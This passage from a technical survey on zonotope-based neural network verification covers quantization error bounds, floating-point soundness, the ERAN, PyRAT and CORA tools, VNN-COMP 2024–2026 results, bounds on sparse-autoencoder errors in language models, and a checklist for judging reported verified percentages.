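Quantization compresses a network by storing its weights and neuron values as small integers times a scale factor. The rounded weights are fixed and known, so the analysis can use them in the ordinary linear rule without an error term. Neuron values are harder to analyze because their rounding depends on the input. After each hidden layer, the quantized network rounds each value to the nearest integer and clamps it to a range from 0 to C. The lower limit of 0 also applies ReLU.

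*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* encloses this staircase function between two parallel lines and adds one new symbol per neuron for rounding and clamping together. There are six cases, depending on where the neuron's bounds lie. If the result is the same integer throughout, the rule returns that integer. If the value stays within the clamping range but crosses a rounding threshold, the result is x + 0.5ε_new, so even a neuron that is always active gets an error symbol. The remaining cases involve clamping. For x in [−4, 4] and a larger C, the rule gives

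y = 0.53x + 0.93 + 1.2ε_new,

while DeepZ's rule for an ordinary ReLU gives 0.5x + 1 + ε_new. Rounding therefore increases the error weight by a fifth.

The paper does not use a difference zonotope. It analyzes the original and the quantized network separately, with independent symbols, and subtracts the results. A second version adds linear constraints to tighten the bounds. The tests compare both with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an earlier tool that tracks the difference layer by layer. They cover ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the quantization error, with the radius of the input region in units of 1/256:

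| Radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds per run, constrained zonotopes 0.38 seconds and QEBVerif 0.56 seconds. For small regions, both kinds of zonotope gave tighter bounds on average than QEBVerif. The advantage was largest at 6 bits, where the constrained zonotope's bounds at radius 6 had a width of 5.1, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. At 10 bits, QEBVerif's bounds were slightly tighter, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

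For larger regions, the zonotope bounds are a poor measure of quantization error. When the radius roughly doubles, from 6 to 13, the plain zonotope's bounds become 23 times as wide. At radius 19, changing the number of bits changes the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, although finer rounding should reduce the error. QEBVerif's bounds are narrower and also valid, so at least three fifths of the plain zonotope's average width at this radius comes from approximation.

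Sharing the input symbols between the two runs barely changed the average width, probably because most of the width comes from the separate errors at the activations. A difference zonotope addresses this problem, but the paper does not test one on quantized networks.

### When the two runs are not close

Difference zonotopes work only if corresponding neurons have similar values. VeryDiff pairs the neurons layer by layer, so both networks need the same number of layers, and it pads the narrower layer with zero rows where widths differ. Pruned and fine-tuned networks usually keep this correspondence. Two networks trained from different random initial weights may give similar outputs but have entirely different hidden neurons. In that case, the term (W₁ − W₂)y is large from the first layer on.

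In that situation, the difference rule can be worse than plain subtraction. Suppose x and y each range over [−1, 1] and share no symbols. Their difference ranges over [−2, 2], and the rule gives the same range after the ReLU. Subtracting the two DeepZ forms gives [−1.5, 1.5], while the true range is [−1, 1]. A verifier can keep the tighter of the two bounds, but even that is 50% wider than the true range here. Teuber and colleagues also note that larger weight differences and accumulated ReLU errors can reduce the speedup.

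The networks in the global robustness tests are also small. The largest has 500 ReLUs, far fewer than DeepZ handled in its local robustness tests. A global proof covers a large region instead of a small ball around one image, so more neurons are unstable, and both runs add error symbols for them. Even at these sizes, the proofs for the LHC and ACAS Xu networks allow each input to change by only 0.001.

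## Rounding errors, tools and how to check a claimed proof

The soundness arguments in the previous sections treat every weight, neuron value and coefficient as an exact real number. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the result of almost every operation is rounded. Rounding in either the running network or the verifier's calculations can invalidate a proof.

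### Why an exact proof can miss the running network

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven decimal digits of precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

A neuron with 1,000 inputs adds up 1,000 products in an order that depends on the software and the processor. A standard worst-case bound on the rounding error, valid for any order, is roughly

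number of products × relative error of one operation × sum of the absolute products.

The relative error of one 32-bit operation is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a neuron sums about 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, its value can be off by up to 0.006. Typical errors are much smaller, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic and shows the right label leading by only 0.001 does not rule out a different label in the running network.

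Rounding inside the verifier can make a proof wrong even for the exact network. For x in [−1, 2], the DeepZ rule for ReLU has slope λ = 2/3 and error weight μ = 1/3. A program that rounds to the nearest three decimals uses 0.667 and 0.333. At x = −1, the highest output its enclosure allows is

−0.667 + 0.333 + 0.333 = −0.001,

so the enclosure leaves out the true output, which is 0. With 64-bit numbers the gaps are only around 10⁻¹⁶, but the enclosure can still miss real outputs.

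### Interval coefficients

Singh and colleagues therefore replace every number in DeepZ's affine forms with an interval that contains the exact value. They round the lower end down and the upper end up. With three decimal places, λ becomes [0.666, 0.667] and μ becomes [0.333, 0.334].

Suppose that the neuron's input is x = 0.5 + 1.5ε₁, which ranges over [−1, 2]. The new weight on ε₁ is

1.5 × [0.666, 0.667] = [0.999, 1.0005], rounded outward to [0.999, 1.001].

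The exact weight, 1, lies inside this interval. The new constant is [0.666, 0.668], and the weight of the new symbol is [0.333, 0.334]. To bound the output, the program uses the least favorable end of each interval, which gives [−0.669, 2.003]. In exact arithmetic, the rule gives [−2/3, 2].

Outward rounding covers the verifier's rounding errors. Singh and colleagues also add error values to cover the network's rounding errors, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. For the neuron with 1,000 inputs, the standard bound would widen the constant's interval by 0.006 on each side in 32-bit arithmetic and by about 10⁻¹¹ in 64-bit arithmetic.

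This doubles both the memory for the generator matrix and the number of multiplications in a linear layer. The loss of precision is usually small, but these errors never cancel. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 10, each layer can make the intervals ten times as wide, so an initial width of 10⁻¹⁶ could reach 10⁻⁷ after nine layers.

Optimization solvers also make rounding errors, and Lemesle and colleagues warn that solver results are often unsound for this reason. Their tool PyRAT therefore bounds constrained zonotopes with the dual estimate described earlier, which needs careful rounding only in the final evaluation.

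### Three claims of soundness

The weakest useful claim is soundness for exact arithmetic. Lemesle and colleagues claim this for PyRAT, which rounds each operation in the most pessimistic direction. Its bounds therefore contain every output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, but they need not cover the rounding that occurs when the network runs. A large enough margin can allow for that rounding. If PyRAT proves that the right label leads by 0.1, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes each score by at most 0.01, the label still leads by at least 0.08.

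DeepZ is claimed to be sound for any rounding mode and any order of floating-point operations. A proof with this property remains valid on another machine if that machine performs the same multiplications and additions at the same precision. The proof does not cover a library that computes convolutions with a different formula, or a quantized version of the network, which needs the rounding rule from the previous section.

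A proof can also apply to one particular implementation with a fixed order of operations, which allows tighter error bounds. If a program adds the 1,000 products in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, each product passes through only ten additions, and the worst-case error falls from 0.006 to less than 0.0001. But a software update that changes the order can invalidate the proof.

Numerical tolerances have also made verdicts unreliable in the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier rules could accept both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it. This could happen because the organizers relaxed the constraints slightly when they checked counterexamples. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the original constraints exactly, and the organizers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property only within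 a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's proof. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a verdict very close to the boundary holds only for that implementation.

### Tools that use zonotopes

ERAN is a verifier from ETH Zurich that includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono. It relies on ELINA, a public library that contains Singh and colleagues' sequential and parallel C implementations of DeepZ's rules. ERAN did not enter VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026, so recent rankings don't show how it compares with current tools.

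PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, comes from the French research institute CEA. In 2026 its developers added support for properties that involve several inputs or several networks, where shared noise symbols are useful. PyRAT is closed source, but licenses are free for academic research. Users can switch off its sound mode to save time.

CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, combines the method from *Out of the Shadows* with input and neuron splitting. It can also train networks on whole sets and analyze networks that control physical systems. zonoLAB builds the exact mixed-integer hybrid zonotopes described earlier.

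### Competition results from 2024 to 2026

PyRAT took second place in VNN-COMP 2024. Teams chose their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test problems, which limits how far they could tune the tools to known cases (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). In 2025, PyRAT ranked third and CORA fourth of seven tools, behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

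In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems. The results of five of the 13 tools were as follows:

| Tool | Place | Proved | Disproved | Wrong or without a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| CORA | 6 | 878 | 898 | 1 |

Vibecheck was a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. It combines zonotopes with linear bounds, mixed-integer programs and splitting.

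The tools that rely mainly on zonotopes did best on networks with few inputs. PyRAT solved all 186 problems for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and CORA solved 184. On 200 problems with CIFAR-100 images, PyRAT found 88 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 127. On 60 problems that Kaulen selected to include many difficult ones, PyRAT found 6 and α,β-CROWN found 27. CORA's rank also reflects that it took part in only 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

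The competition rankings are weak evidence that a tool handles rounding errors soundly. PyRAT used a machine with a graphics processor in 2026, and any analysis on that processor would have run without PyRAT's sound mode. In most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organizers count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The scoring discourages guessing, since a wrong answer loses 150 points, a correct one earns 10 and "unknown" earns none.

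Two benchmarks test for false proofs more directly. SoundnessBench includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, and the answer to each is known from its construction. In the longer term, the organizers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Language models

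In September 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applied CORA to parts of language models. Researchers often interpret these models by training a second network to imitate one part of the model with few neurons active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal vector for a token, and a transcoder reproduces the output of one fully connected block. The active neurons serve as an explanation, which is trustworthy only if the imitation is close.

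The analysis bounds the imitation's largest error at one layer. For each of 200 test sentences, the input set is a box around the vectors that the sentence's paraphrases produce at that layer. CORA then looks for the smallest δ for which it can prove that no entry of the imitation's output is off by more than δ. Attacks on the same box give a lower bound on the true largest error.

GPT-2, the smallest of the five models, has 124 million parameters and vectors with 768 entries, and its autoencoder has 24,576 neurons. The usual zonotope after the autoencoder's ReLUs could need 25,344 generators, which would take about 5 GB. But the autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer, and intervals give that layer's exact input bounds because the input set is a box. CORA can therefore compute the ReLU slopes first and multiply them and the two linear layers into a single 768 × 768 matrix, which gives the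 same bounds with far less memory. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, CORA proved errors below 1 for a typical sentence, which is about as much as the model's own vectors change within the input sets. The bounds were much larger at later layers. At layer 6, retraining the autoencoder for verifiability reduced the bound by about 90%, but its median was still about 50. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active neurons provably stayed among the top 20. The errors that attacks found also grew with depth, so loose zonotopes can't be the only cause of the larger bounds.

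The largest imitation network tested was an autoencoder with 131,072 neurons for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. At layer 1, with one word replaced by a synonym, attacks gave a lower bound of 0.055 on the median error, and CORA gave an upper bound of 0.225. With the whole sentence rephrased, the bounds were 0.187 and 1.935. The autoencoder keeps only its 32 largest activations, and enclosing this selection widens the gap between the bounds.

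None of this proves a property of a whole language model. Each box comes from sampled paraphrases, because sets passed through the earlier layers often become too loose to be useful. The paper proposes verifying one block at a time and checking that each block's output set fits inside the next block's input box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes used so far are about five times too small for this.

### Checking a reported percentage

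A claim such as "97% verified" depends on choices the number doesn't show. The checks below start with the property and end with the cases the verifier left undecided.

1. Identify the input set, including the norm, the radius and the pixel scale. A radius of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof about brightening does not cover other changes of the same size.

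2. Check whether the proof includes preprocessing. Many programs subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the proof starts after this step, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to only 0.025 in the original image.

3. Find out how the developers trained the network, and look at its accuracy. DeepZ's 97% came from a network trained to be verifiable, and such training often lowers accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in VNN-COMP 2026, trained for a radius of 8/255, has an accuracy of 57.2% and a verified rate of 35.5%.

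4. Count the images and check what the percentage is a share of. With 50 proofs for 100 randomly chosen images, the rate for all images could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Some papers leave out misclassified images. If a network classifies 60% of images correctly and the verifier proves 90% of those robust, the share of all images is 54%.

5. Compare time limits and hardware. DeepZ had ten minutes per run in 2018, while one VNN-COMP benchmark allows 20 seconds per problem.

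6. Establish which claim of soundness the tool makes, and whether the reported runs used the mode that supports it. If the tool ignores rounding, the smallest proved margin shows how much numerical error the result can tolerate.

7. See how the percentage treats unknown results and timeouts. For two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a radius of 2/255, Ladner and colleagues give verified rates of 66.0% and 60.3%, with timeouts on a further 6.6% and 14.3% of images. If every timeout hides a robust image, the true rates are 72.6% and 74.6%, so the network with the lower verified rate may be the more robust one.

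8. Look for a counterexample search on the unproved cases, with every counterexample confirmed on the original network. The true number of robust images lies between the number proved and the number on which attacks failed. Stronger attacks can lower the upper figure, and a more precise analysis can raise the lower one.
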